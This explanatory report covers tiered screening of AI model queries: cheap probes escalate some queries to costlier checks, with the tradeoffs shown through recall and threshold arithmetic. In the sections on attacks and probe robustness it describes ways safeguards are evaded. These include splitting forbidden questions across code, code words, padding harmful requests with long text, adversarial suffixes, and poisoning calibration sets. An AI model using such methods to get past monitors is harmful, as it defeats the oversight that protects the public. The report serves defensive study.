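# Tiered screening of AI model queries under limits on capacity and delay

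## Why providers check some queries more closely than others

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models, programs that write text in reply to users' queries. Almost all queries are harmless, but a very small share come from people who want help with something dangerous. Providers worry most about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get the model to answer anyway. Providers therefore also run separate automated checks on both the queries and the model's replies.

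Tiered screening is one way to organise those checks. A check that needs little computing runs on every query, and a more accurate one that needs more runs only on the few that the first marks as suspicious. Providers do this to save computing and avoid frustrating ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system was hard to deploy because it needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real queries. That system checked all traffic with the same classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). Airports and seaports faced the same problem decades earlier, and specialists in operations research, the mathematics of using scarce resources well, have worked on it since.

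### The path of one exchange

When a user sends a prompt, the model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most chat products show the user each token roughly as the model produces it. The prompt and response together form an exchange, which is the unit that providers screen.

The earliest possible check happens before the model writes anything. It can stop a bad request before the model generates any of a response, but it can examine only the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the words of a forbidden question across several functions in some code and told the model to put them together, so that no single part of the prompt looked like a question about weapons.

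During generation, a provider can check the response in batches of tokens and cut it off partway, but the user keeps whatever has already arrived. Holding back the whole response until a check has finished prevents this but makes the user wait. OpenAI does both, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and its monitoring covers user messages, the model's calls to outside tools, and the final output. OpenAI may withhold output from users it has already flagged until the monitor has cleared it. In other cases, the monitor runs alongside the model and interrupts it. A provider that has kept the text can also check it hours or days after delivery.

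Checking a response together with its prompt matters because attackers had persuaded models to write in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which a check that read only the response was unlikely to notice. Cunningham and colleagues replaced their separate prompt and response checks with one classifier that reads the prompt first and then each new batch of response tokens together with the prompt. Hired attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in about 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. That is roughly half the rate, though a rate based on only two cases is uncertain.

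### Two tiers and the words for measuring them

The first tier checks every exchange and uses little compute. OpenAI uses a small classifier that determines only whether a conversation concerns biology, while Anthropic uses an activation probe, which reads internal states that the model has computed anyway. The second tier uses more compute, and at both companies it is a language model. The escalation rate is the share of all exchanges that the first tier sends to the second. A flag is the screening system's final decision that an exchange is harmful. The provider then decides separately how to respond, such as by refusing, handing the query to a weaker model or looking into the account.

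Three numbers describe how well a check sorts:

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly marks as harmful.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful.

Precision depends directly on how common harm is, whereas recall and the false positive rate do not, because recall is measured only on harmful cases and the false positive rate only on harmless ones. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's second tier reached 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision. The precision figure is a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where harmful exchanges are much rarer and most harmless ones are much easier to recognise.

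A stricter check usually catches more harmful queries but also flags more harmless ones. Aviation researchers describe the same trade-off in terms of false clears (threats that raise no alarm) and false alarms. As INFORMS's *Making Skies Safer* (2008) points out, an airport that let everybody board unscreened would have a false alarm rate of zero and a false clear rate of 100%. Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach when it launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting that many people with innocent questions would be diverted to a less capable model. A better check can ease the trade-off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut these diversions by about 85%, while the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses.

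Throughput and latency describe the burden of checking. Throughput is how many exchanges a tier can check in a given time; latency is the wait that a check adds for one user. Improving one can worsen the other, because a graphics processor does more total work when it serves many requests together. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured this on a current Nvidia chip running a small language model. With one user, the chip wrote 445 tokens a second, one every 2.15 milliseconds. With sixteen, the total rose to 2,346 tokens a second, but each user waited 6.35 milliseconds per token. At those speeds, a second-tier check that wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would take about 1.1 seconds alone and 3.2 seconds in company. (The two researchers are developing a rival chip, and they ran Nvidia's on standard software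 without tuning, so a provider could probably do better.)

### A running example

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. The first tier escalates 5% of all traffic, including 95% of the harmful exchanges. The second tier flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones that reach it.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
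| Escalated to the second tier | 95 | 499,905 | 500,000 |
| Flagged | about 85 | about 5,000 | about 5,085 |

The system catches about 85 of the 100 harmful exchanges, missing 5 at the first tier and about 10 at the second. It also flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges, or 0.05% of traffic. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is therefore about 1.7%.

The escalation and flag rates are realistic. When Anthropic ran its newer system silently on real traffic in December 2025, the first tier escalated about 5.5% of it and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The figure of 100 harmful exchanges is an assumption. A provider would struggle to measure the real number, because it can't count the harmful exchanges that no check caught.

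Tiered screening saves a great deal of computing and misses few additional harmful exchanges. The first tier handles all ten million exchanges a day, an average of 116 a second, while the second tier receives about 6 a second. Running the second tier on everything would mean twenty times as many of its compute-intensive checks. If its error rates stayed the same, it would catch 90 harmful exchanges instead of 85 and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Its false positive rate would probably fall, though, because the harmless exchanges that the first tier now filters out are the easy ones.

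The low precision looks like a defect in the checks, but it follows almost entirely from rarity. Before any screening there is 1 harmful exchange for every 99,999 harmless ones. The first tier passes on 95% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless, which multiplies the odds of harm by 19. The second tier passes 90% and 1%, which multiplies them by 90. Together the two tiers raise the odds about 1,700-fold, an impressive piece of sorting, and the result is still only 1 to 58. In general, when harm is rare,

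odds that a flag is correct ≈ (share of traffic that is harmful × recall) ÷ false positive rate,

with recall and the false positive rate taken over the whole system. Here that is 0.00001 × 0.855 ÷ 0.0005, or 0.017.

Even if both tiers caught every harmful exchange, precision would rise only from 1.7% to 2.0%. To make half of all flags correct, the provider would have to cut the second tier's false positive rate from 1% to about 0.017%, or one in nearly 6,000 harmless exchanges, without losing any recall.

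The same argument arose earlier in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging a test for it. For example, if one person in 10,000 has a disease, a medical test that is 99% accurate is wrong about 99 of every 100 people it marks as ill.

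Axelsson worried that the people reviewing alarms would learn to ignore them. He had no experiments on computer security staff to cite and relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories, but the workload alone supports his concern. At five minutes per flag, the 5,085 flags in the example would fill the working day of 53 reviewers, with the equivalent of 52 spending it on harmless exchanges. Acting on every flag is expensive, and ignoring flags makes the system pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses one answer, which is to wait for further signals about the same user before responding. A 1.7% chance that a flag is correct may be perfectly acceptable for an automatic, mild response to a single exchange, since only one harmless exchange in 2,000 is affected, but it is far too low to justify banning someone.

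### How airports and ports came to the same design

From the early 1970s until 1998, US airports screened every passenger the same way, on the reasoning that anyone could be a threat. In 1998 they began using a computer system that selected some passengers based on booking information, and they screened those passengers' checked bags for explosives. The new reasoning was that most passengers pose no threat, so expensive equipment does more good when it is used on a few. Many airports also lacked the machines to scan even the selected passengers' bags, according to INFORMS. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress ordered explosives screening for all checked baggage by the end of 2002.

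Jacobson's *Dynamic, Risk-Based Aviation Security Screening Policy Performance Analysis Using Simulation* (2012) diagrams selective screening as a queue, a primary screening for everyone, and a secondary screening for some. With the labels changed, the same diagram would work for an AI provider. TSA (2025), the agency that runs US airport checkpoints, found 6,678 firearms there in 2024. Security Today's *TSA Intercepts 6,678 Firearms at Airport Security Checkpoints in 2024* (2025) gives this as 7.4 per million people screened, or about one in 135,000, which is close to the one in 100,000 of the running example. The true rate is somewhat higher because officers miss some firearms, but would-be hijackers are far rarer than people carrying firearms.

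The SAFE Port Act of 2006 wrote two tiers of seaport screening into law. The text published by the Senate Commerce Committee requires customs officials to screen all incoming containers to identify the high-risk ones, and then to scan or search all of those. About 12 million containers a year enter US ports. Officials check every one for radiation and put about 5% of those arriving by sea through X-ray or gamma-ray imaging, according to a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) summary reprinted by beSpacific (2016). A later mandate required every container to be imaged before it reached the country, with a deadline of 2012. By 2016 the government had extended that deadline three times, and CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* lists the obstacles as cost, shipping delays, and foreign ports that might refuse to take part.

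### Where queries differ from travellers

The comparison is useful, but four differences limit how far results from airports carry over.

A risk score is less useful for an account than for a traveller, because a banned user can easily open another account, while a traveller usually has only one passport. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and train their own models on the answers. One reseller ran over 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Providers can make accounts harder to open, and OpenAI may ask developers for payment or identity details before it grants access to its stronger models, but honest customers must meet these requirements too.

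An adversary can also try again immediately, unlike someone caught with a weapon at airport security. A user can reword a failed prompt within seconds, and one known technique sends hundreds of slight variations in the hope that one will work. The running example has an overall recall of 85.5%, so if attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 79% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a check that recognises one wording will often recognise similar ones. Ten attempts would also produce eight or nine flags, which is strong evidence against the user if they all came from one account.

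A provider can check a query again later, unlike airport staff, who cannot search a bag once the passenger has left the checkpoint. A stored exchange can go through a slower check that night or a better one next month. A late check cannot take back an answer, but it can lead to a ban or reveal a weakness in the defences. It also requires the provider to keep the text. In June 2026 Anthropic began to retain exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers previously promised no retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Many of those customers objected, and by September Anthropic had switched to keeping the records in storage that the customer controls, where automated systems still search them for signs of misuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* adds that OpenAI had announced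 its own method of monitoring without retention shortly before.

Finally, harm may build up over many exchanges, none of which looks harmful alone. Airports face a partly similar problem when passengers each carry one component of a bomb, but for language models the problem is routine. A typical prompt from the laboratories' campaign asked the model to act as an expert data analyst, and only the tens of thousands of near-copies across hundreds of accounts revealed the campaign. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* therefore argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient. OpenAI rates as low the risk that a user could collect innocent-looking pieces of biology across sessions, because novices in its own tests gained no significant advantage, but this leaves open what an expert could do. The running example excludes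 harm that builds up in this way, since a good enough check could recognise each of its 100 harmful exchanges individually.

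## What the cheap first check looks at

The first tier runs on every exchange, so it can account for most of the total cost even when each check costs little. In one Anthropic system, built by Cunningham and colleagues, the first tier was a language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second tier and escalated about 10% of exchanges to it. For every 100 exchanges, the first tier cost as much as about 33 second-tier checks, while the second tier ran about 10 times, so the first tier accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

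The first tier also limits how much harm the system can catch, since an exchange it does not escalate normally gets no further check. False positives matter less because each one adds only a second-tier check. A good first tier therefore has high recall at an escalation rate the provider can support. Harmful exchanges are so rare that the escalation rate nearly equals the first tier's false positive rate. The running example assumed 95% recall at a 5% escalation rate, which published tests suggest is hard to achieve once traffic differs from the data used to build the check.

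### Topic classifiers and small language models

A topic classifier, such as OpenAI's for biology, identifies the subject of a conversation and leaves the second tier to judge whether it is harmful. Subject is easier to recognise than intent, and a user who disguises a dangerous question as homework is usually still writing about biology. But the classifier also escalates harmless conversations on the subject. That is probably acceptable for biology but less so for hacking, where it would have to escalate a great deal of ordinary programming. In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common and valuable requests for help with defence.

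A small language model can judge harm directly, but it has to process the whole text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Smaller models cost less and usually classify text less accurately, although training them for the task helps a lot. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf guard model (a language model for spotting harmful text) needed a false positive rate of 5–10% to match the recall that fine-tuned versions had at 1%.

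### Activation probes

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list at each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. These numbers are the activations. They carry information about what the text means, because the model uses them to work out what to write next. An activation probe takes them as its input. The simplest kind is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

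score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

Here the x's are the d activations for one token, and the weights (the w's) and b are constants. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score)), then converts the score into a probability of harm. Developers collect text labeled harmful or harmless and adjust the weights, but not the language model itself, until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

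Each weight in a probe requires one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, assuming 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because the provider has already computed the activations to answer the user. The probe also uses the large model's representation of the text, whereas a small classifier has to build its own.

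In tests on prompts about biological weapons, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their better linear probes roughly matched a dedicated classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the main model. They also retrained only the main model's last layer as a classifier, reusing the computation from the earlier layers. This performed about as well as a dedicated classifier with a 25% compute overhead, while adding roughly 4% by their illustrative estimate. Some of the test prompts were written by attackers targeting other defences, so the results don't show how well a probe withstands someone trying to fool it.

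### From token scores to one decision

A linear probe produces a score for every token, and a prompt can contain a million tokens. The provider has to combine these scores into one number and compare it with a threshold. There are several ways to do this:

- **Mean.** Average the scores of all tokens. A short harmful passage can vanish in a long text: if 200 tokens score +5 and 899,800 others score −1, the average is −0.9987.
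- **Moving average.** Update a running score after each token, averageₜ = 0.5 × scoreₜ + 0.5 × averageₜ₋₁, and keep the highest value it reaches. With these settings the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight.
- **Maximum over windows.** Average the scores within every stretch of, say, 10 neighbouring tokens and keep the highest average.
- **Attention.** Learn a second set of weights that rates how relevant each token is, and take an average in which relevant tokens count for more: Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(q·yⱼ). Here yⱼ is the activations for token j after a small neural network has transformed them, q rates relevance and v rates harm. A probe usually has several such pairs, or heads, and adds up their results.
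- **MultiMax.** For each head, drop the averaging and keep only the highest v·yⱼ.

Kramár and colleagues compared how well these designs detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained nearly all the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of text. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start, at the end or shortly before the end of a prompt full of code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the red-team set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and another model confirmed that the answers were still harmful.

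| Check | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed | Long harmless prompts marked as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax after training | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
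| Attention probe over windows (the selected design) | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The mean fails on long prompts, as the arithmetic suggests. Plain attention does little better, probably because its weights have to add up to 1 over all tokens, so a million slightly relevant tokens can outweigh a few important ones. Windows largely solve this. Training on long prompts also solves it, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. MultiMax, when applied to a probe trained for attention, catches nearly everything but also flags 44% of long harmless prompts, since a longer text has more chances to produce a high score.

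A probe that misses 42% of the red-team attacks looks useless as a first tier, but this figure overstates the problem. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold for a check that works alone, and counted a false positive on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A first tier would have a lower threshold and would miss fewer attacks, though the error rates at one threshold don't reveal how many fewer. On the other hand, the red-team set is a fairly mild test. The attacking model rewrote each request once and got no feedback. (An earlier version with repeated attempts and feedback did not do significantly better.)

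The table also gives little reason to prefer a small language model as the first tier. Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks and about as many red-team attacks as the selected probe did, and it cost far more.

Other ways of combining token scores sometimes do better than windows and maxima. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage, such as requests for medical advice. Of the six methods they tried, attention, the plain mean and a mean weighted towards high-scoring tokens did best overall. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, so an average loses little. But a request for a weapon recipe can be a single sentence, which an attacker can surround with any amount of harmless text to lower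 the average. Methods that pick out a short passage therefore seem safer for a first tier that faces attackers, provided that the second tier can handle the extra false positives.

### Training a probe to score unfinished responses

The DeepMind probes scored complete prompts. To cut off a harmful response partway, a provider needs a usable score after every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless explanation of how bacteria grow, and only one goes on to discuss weapons. Ordinary training weights the error at every token equally. Because one of the two exchanges is labelled harmful, this pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening.

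Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. First, they smooth the scores during training by averaging them over 16 neighbouring tokens before measuring the error, so one odd token cannot produce a verdict of "harmful" by itself. In live use they substitute a moving average, so the system stores one number instead of the last 16.

The second change is to weight the errors:

loss = Σ weightₜ × errorₜ, where weightₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(zₖ/τ)

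In this formula, zₜ is the smoothed score at token t, errorₜ is a standard penalty that grows when the probe is confident and wrong, and τ is a constant set to 1. If three positions in an exchange score −4, −4 and +3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe receives almost no penalty for low scores on a harmless opening, as long as it scores highly once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the weighting concentrates the penalty on the worst false alarm, which is appropriate because a single false alarm is enough to cut off a response.

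They tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had sought information about weapons. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. A probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It did better than the small language model they had previously used as the first tier and almost as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The hired attackers had not been trying to get past the probe. When others later attacked a full two-tier system with a probe as its first tier, they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

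*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) also found that counting every token equally gives worse results. Its training method did slightly better than Anthropic's at both identifying harmful responses and locating the harmful part.

Streaming also affects the choice of threshold. If a probe wrongly marked one token in 10,000 and its errors were independent, it would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless responses that are 1,000 tokens long. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together, but a threshold that wrongly marks very few tokens can still interrupt far too many harmless responses. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) addresses this by basing the threshold on the highest score in each safe response. Its calibration set contained only 28 safe responses, enough to demonstrate the method but far too few to set a false positive rate of 1%.

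### Buying accuracy with a little more computing

A linear probe weighs each activation separately, so it cannot represent two activations that signal harm only in combination. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms for such combinations:

score = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, for k = 2 to 5 and r = 1 to 64

Here z is the list of activations averaged over the prompt, and the other symbols are learned constants. Multiplying out the squared terms gives products of two activations, the cubed terms give products of three, and so on. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part and freeze it, then add and train the squared terms and freeze those, and do the same for each higher power. The polynomial therefore still works as a classifier if it is cut off after any power. The system can stop after the linear part for an easy prompt, and it computes further terms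 only while the probability remains close to 50%.

On Gemma 3 27B, the full polynomial raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only slightly, from 88.03 to 88.86 out of 100. On Qwen3-30B it made almost no difference, with 85.57 against 85.53. Improvements were larger for some categories of harm. But on Gemma the polynomial had scored 98.34 on validation prompts from the same source as its training data, so its score fell by 9.48 points on the test set, more than ten times the gain from the extra terms. The method also averages activations over the whole prompt, which probably makes it as vulnerable to long prompts as the mean-pooled linear probe.

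*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a way to take the whole text into account with little extra computation. Many recent models include a small extra layer for speculative decoding, which speeds up writing by having this layer draft several tokens ahead and the main model check them together. The draft layer has already processed the conversation and stored its intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues append one to five artificial tokens to the text, run the draft layer on them, and apply a linear probe to the output. Because the artificial tokens can draw on the stored results for any earlier token, the probe can detect a short passage in a long text. Only the artificial tokens and the probe need training, about 18,000 parameters for Qwen3.5-27B.

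Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-9B with safety prompts in several languages. MultiMax sorted 80.5% of them correctly, against 78.2% for a draft-layer probe with two artificial tokens. Two dedicated 8-billion-parameter safety models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, scored 74.5% and 67.3%. When they ran the same probes on a different set of prompts without retraining, the draft-layer probe scored 79.0%, while MultiMax fell to 69.0%. This is only one change of data on one model, and overall accuracy on a test set that is half harmful doesn't measure recall at a 5% escalation rate. Still, the result suggests that the most accurate probe on familiar data may be the wrong one to deploy.

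### Recall when the traffic changes

Many studies summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at an escalation rate that a provider could sustain. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged more than 0.91 on six datasets unlike their training data, but the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. Recall was much better at false positive rates of 20–40%, but a first tier operating at those rates would escalate at least a fifth of all traffic.

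In *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested what happens when a developer sets the threshold on harmless text that differs from real traffic. They trained linear probes on four small open models and set the thresholds so that the probes marked 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On real conversations with chatbots, the probes marked 12–20% of harmless prompts in one collection and 15–26% in another. In the running example, this increase would multiply the second tier's work by two and a half to five.

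With these loose thresholds, the probes caught 77–95% of attacks on average across twelve kinds of published jailbreak. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real prompts to restore the 5% rate, recall fell to 40–71%. At a 1% rate it was 19–42%, although the AUROC was still between 0.88 and 0.95. Both recall ranges are well below the 95% in the running example. A large provider should do better, since these probes were trained on only 1,600 prompts, which included none of the tested jailbreaks. But attackers keep inventing jailbreaks that no provider has trained on.

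The averages hide near-total failures against attacks that append a string of characters designed to defeat the model's safety training. At the 5% setting, the linear probes caught at most 0.2% of these attacks on three of the four models. A much cruder check, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is, caught all of them on three models, even at 1%. It caught few attacks of other kinds, so it would work better alongside a probe than in place of one. Small changes in the threshold can also have a large effect on recall. For another detector in the study, recall on the same attack rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. That improvement would be well worth sending an extra 2% of traffic to the second tier.

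Even ordinary changes in traffic, such as typos, can weaken a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three common typos to each message, and their probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The probe used only the activations at the end of the message, and some of the typos were close to that point. A typo strongly alters the activations where it occurs, but most of the effect fades within about ten tokens. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss to less than one percentage point. Appending a short fixed text and taking the activations from there worked about as well. Unfamiliar sources of text did more damage. When they left an entire dataset out of training and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos.

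The first check can also flag harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged 29–42% of such prompts in an independent set. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". In a first tier these mistakes only waste computing, but their number depends on what people ask about. A provider with many biologists or security engineers among its customers should therefore expect a higher escalation rate than a general test set would suggest. Using examples from the provider's own traffic helps, and McKenzie and colleagues saw an improvement with as few as 32.

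Providers also update their models often, and a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed across 16 public model updates and ran 18 tests. They had set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but the rate at least doubled in 10 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only the AUROC would have missed the increase.

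The provider can easily restore the false positive rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until the target share scores above it. Checking recall is harder, because it requires harmful examples that resemble what attackers are currently trying. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 with harmful prompts that the probe scored highly. Since the target was also 1%, these ten prompts were enough to raise the threshold to the level of their own scores, and the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. By the same logic, an attacker would need to plant about 50 prompts in a set of that size to do this to a first tier with a 5% target.

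## When to escalate to the expensive check

The first tier's threshold determines how much work the second tier has and which harmful exchanges never reach it. Lowering the threshold increases both recall and the second tier's workload, and two short formulas give the amounts.

### What a cascade costs and catches

Every exchange incurs the cost of the first check, c₁. A share e of them, the escalation rate, also incurs the cost of the second, c₂. The average is therefore

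mean cost per exchange = c₁ + e·c₂

If a second-tier check uses 1 unit of compute, the older cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built with a small language model as its first tier used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per query, 57% less than running the second tier on everything. Even with no escalation, it could not have saved more than 67%, because the first tier alone used a third as much compute as the second. Halving the escalation rate would have cut the cascade's compute by only 12%. A probe uses almost no compute, so with a probe as the first tier, halving the escalation rate nearly halves the total.

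A harmful exchange has to trip both checks before the system flags it, so

recall = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first tier escalates and r₂ is the share of those that the second tier flags. In the running example this is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. With a first tier like the simple probes that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, which caught 40–71% of published jailbreaks at a 5% escalation rate, the example's second tier would bring overall recall to 36–64%. Even a perfect second tier could not raise it above r₁. False positive rates multiply in the same way, and here that helps: 5% × 1% is 0.05%.

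### When both tiers make the same mistakes

The r₂ in the formula is the second tier's recall on the harmful exchanges that reach it. A developer who tests the second tier separately measures something else, its recall on all harmful exchanges. Call that a. The two differ if the tiers tend to miss the same things, and the formula becomes

recall = r₁·a + ρ·√(r₁(1 − r₁)·a(1 − a))

where ρ is the correlation between the two tiers' catches. Suppose r₁ is 95% and a is 90%. With no correlation, recall is 85.5%, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is 88.8%. The most it can be is 90%, when the second tier would also have missed everything that the first tier clears. The least is 85%, when it would have caught all of it. Shared blind spots therefore make a cascade look better relative to its second tier, since the first tier then throws away only what the second could not have used.

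Correlation between the two tiers' errors matters far more for harmless exchanges than for harmful ones. Suppose the first tier flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second would flag 1% if run on all of them. If the errors are independent, the cascade flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. If the first tier also flags every harmless exchange that the second would flag, the cascade flags 1%, twenty times as many. An expensive check therefore works best with a first tier that wrongly flags different harmless exchanges.

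This explains an odd result in the 2025 Anthropic study. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used their largest and most accurate classifier as the second tier and tried various classifiers that needed less compute as the first. Some of these cascades did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a first tier with a low threshold remove many more exchanges that the second tier would wrongly flag than ones it would rightly flag. The provider can then lower the second tier's threshold until false positives return to their old level, and may catch more additional harmful exchanges than the first tier missed.

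The best first tiers in the study cut screening costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. By the study's illustrative figures, a probe costs 0.1% as much as the largest classifier, so it can escalate up to 9.9% of harmless prompts and still cut costs tenfold. Retraining the main model's last layer gives a more accurate first tier but costs 4.25%, so it can escalate only 5.75%. If the total budget is 5% of the largest classifier's cost, the retrained layer can escalate just 0.75% of prompts while the probe can escalate 4.9%, and the probe did best at such budgets. Many of the harmless test prompts were chosen to sound dangerous, so the same thresholds should escalate fewer prompts and save more on ordinary traffic.

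The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because r₁ depends on what attackers are currently sending. If they find a kind of request that the first tier reliably scores as safe, r₁ for those requests falls towards zero, and improving the second tier won't help catch them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give this warning themselves.

### Where to put a single threshold

The simplest rule is to escalate every exchange that scores above a single threshold and clear the rest. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold by recall. They first adjusted the second tier so that, working alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Then they lowered the first tier's threshold until it caught the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets, and accepted the resulting 10% escalation rate.

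A provider could also weigh costs and benefits for each exchange. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful given its first-tier score, M the cost of missing a harmful exchange, F the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless one, and f₂ the second tier's false positive rate. Escalating is better than clearing if

p·r₂·M > c₂ + (1 − p)·f₂·F

The left side is the harm the second check prevents on average. The right side is the check's computing cost plus the expected cost of a false flag.

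Suppose, using invented prices, that in the running example a second-tier check costs a tenth of a cent and a false flag costs ten cents in annoyance and lost business. The first tier clears about 9.5 million exchanges a day, 5 of them harmful. Sending all of these to the second tier as well would cost $9,500 in computing and produce about 95,000 more false flags, which would cost another $9,500. It would catch 4 or 5 more harmful exchanges, at about $4,200 each. A provider that puts the expected damage from a missed exchange well above $4,200 should escalate everything it can, and its threshold then depends on how much hardware it has and how long users will wait. A provider screening for milder content, such as insults, should escalate much less.

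### Two thresholds

With a single threshold, the first tier can clear an exchange but cannot flag one. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds in their cascade at Google DeepMind, which paired a probe with a language model. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. They first placed the thresholds at equal distances from the probe's normal cut-off, then set each one independently. Setting them independently is better because a probe's wrong flags and wrong clearances are rarely equally common or equally serious.

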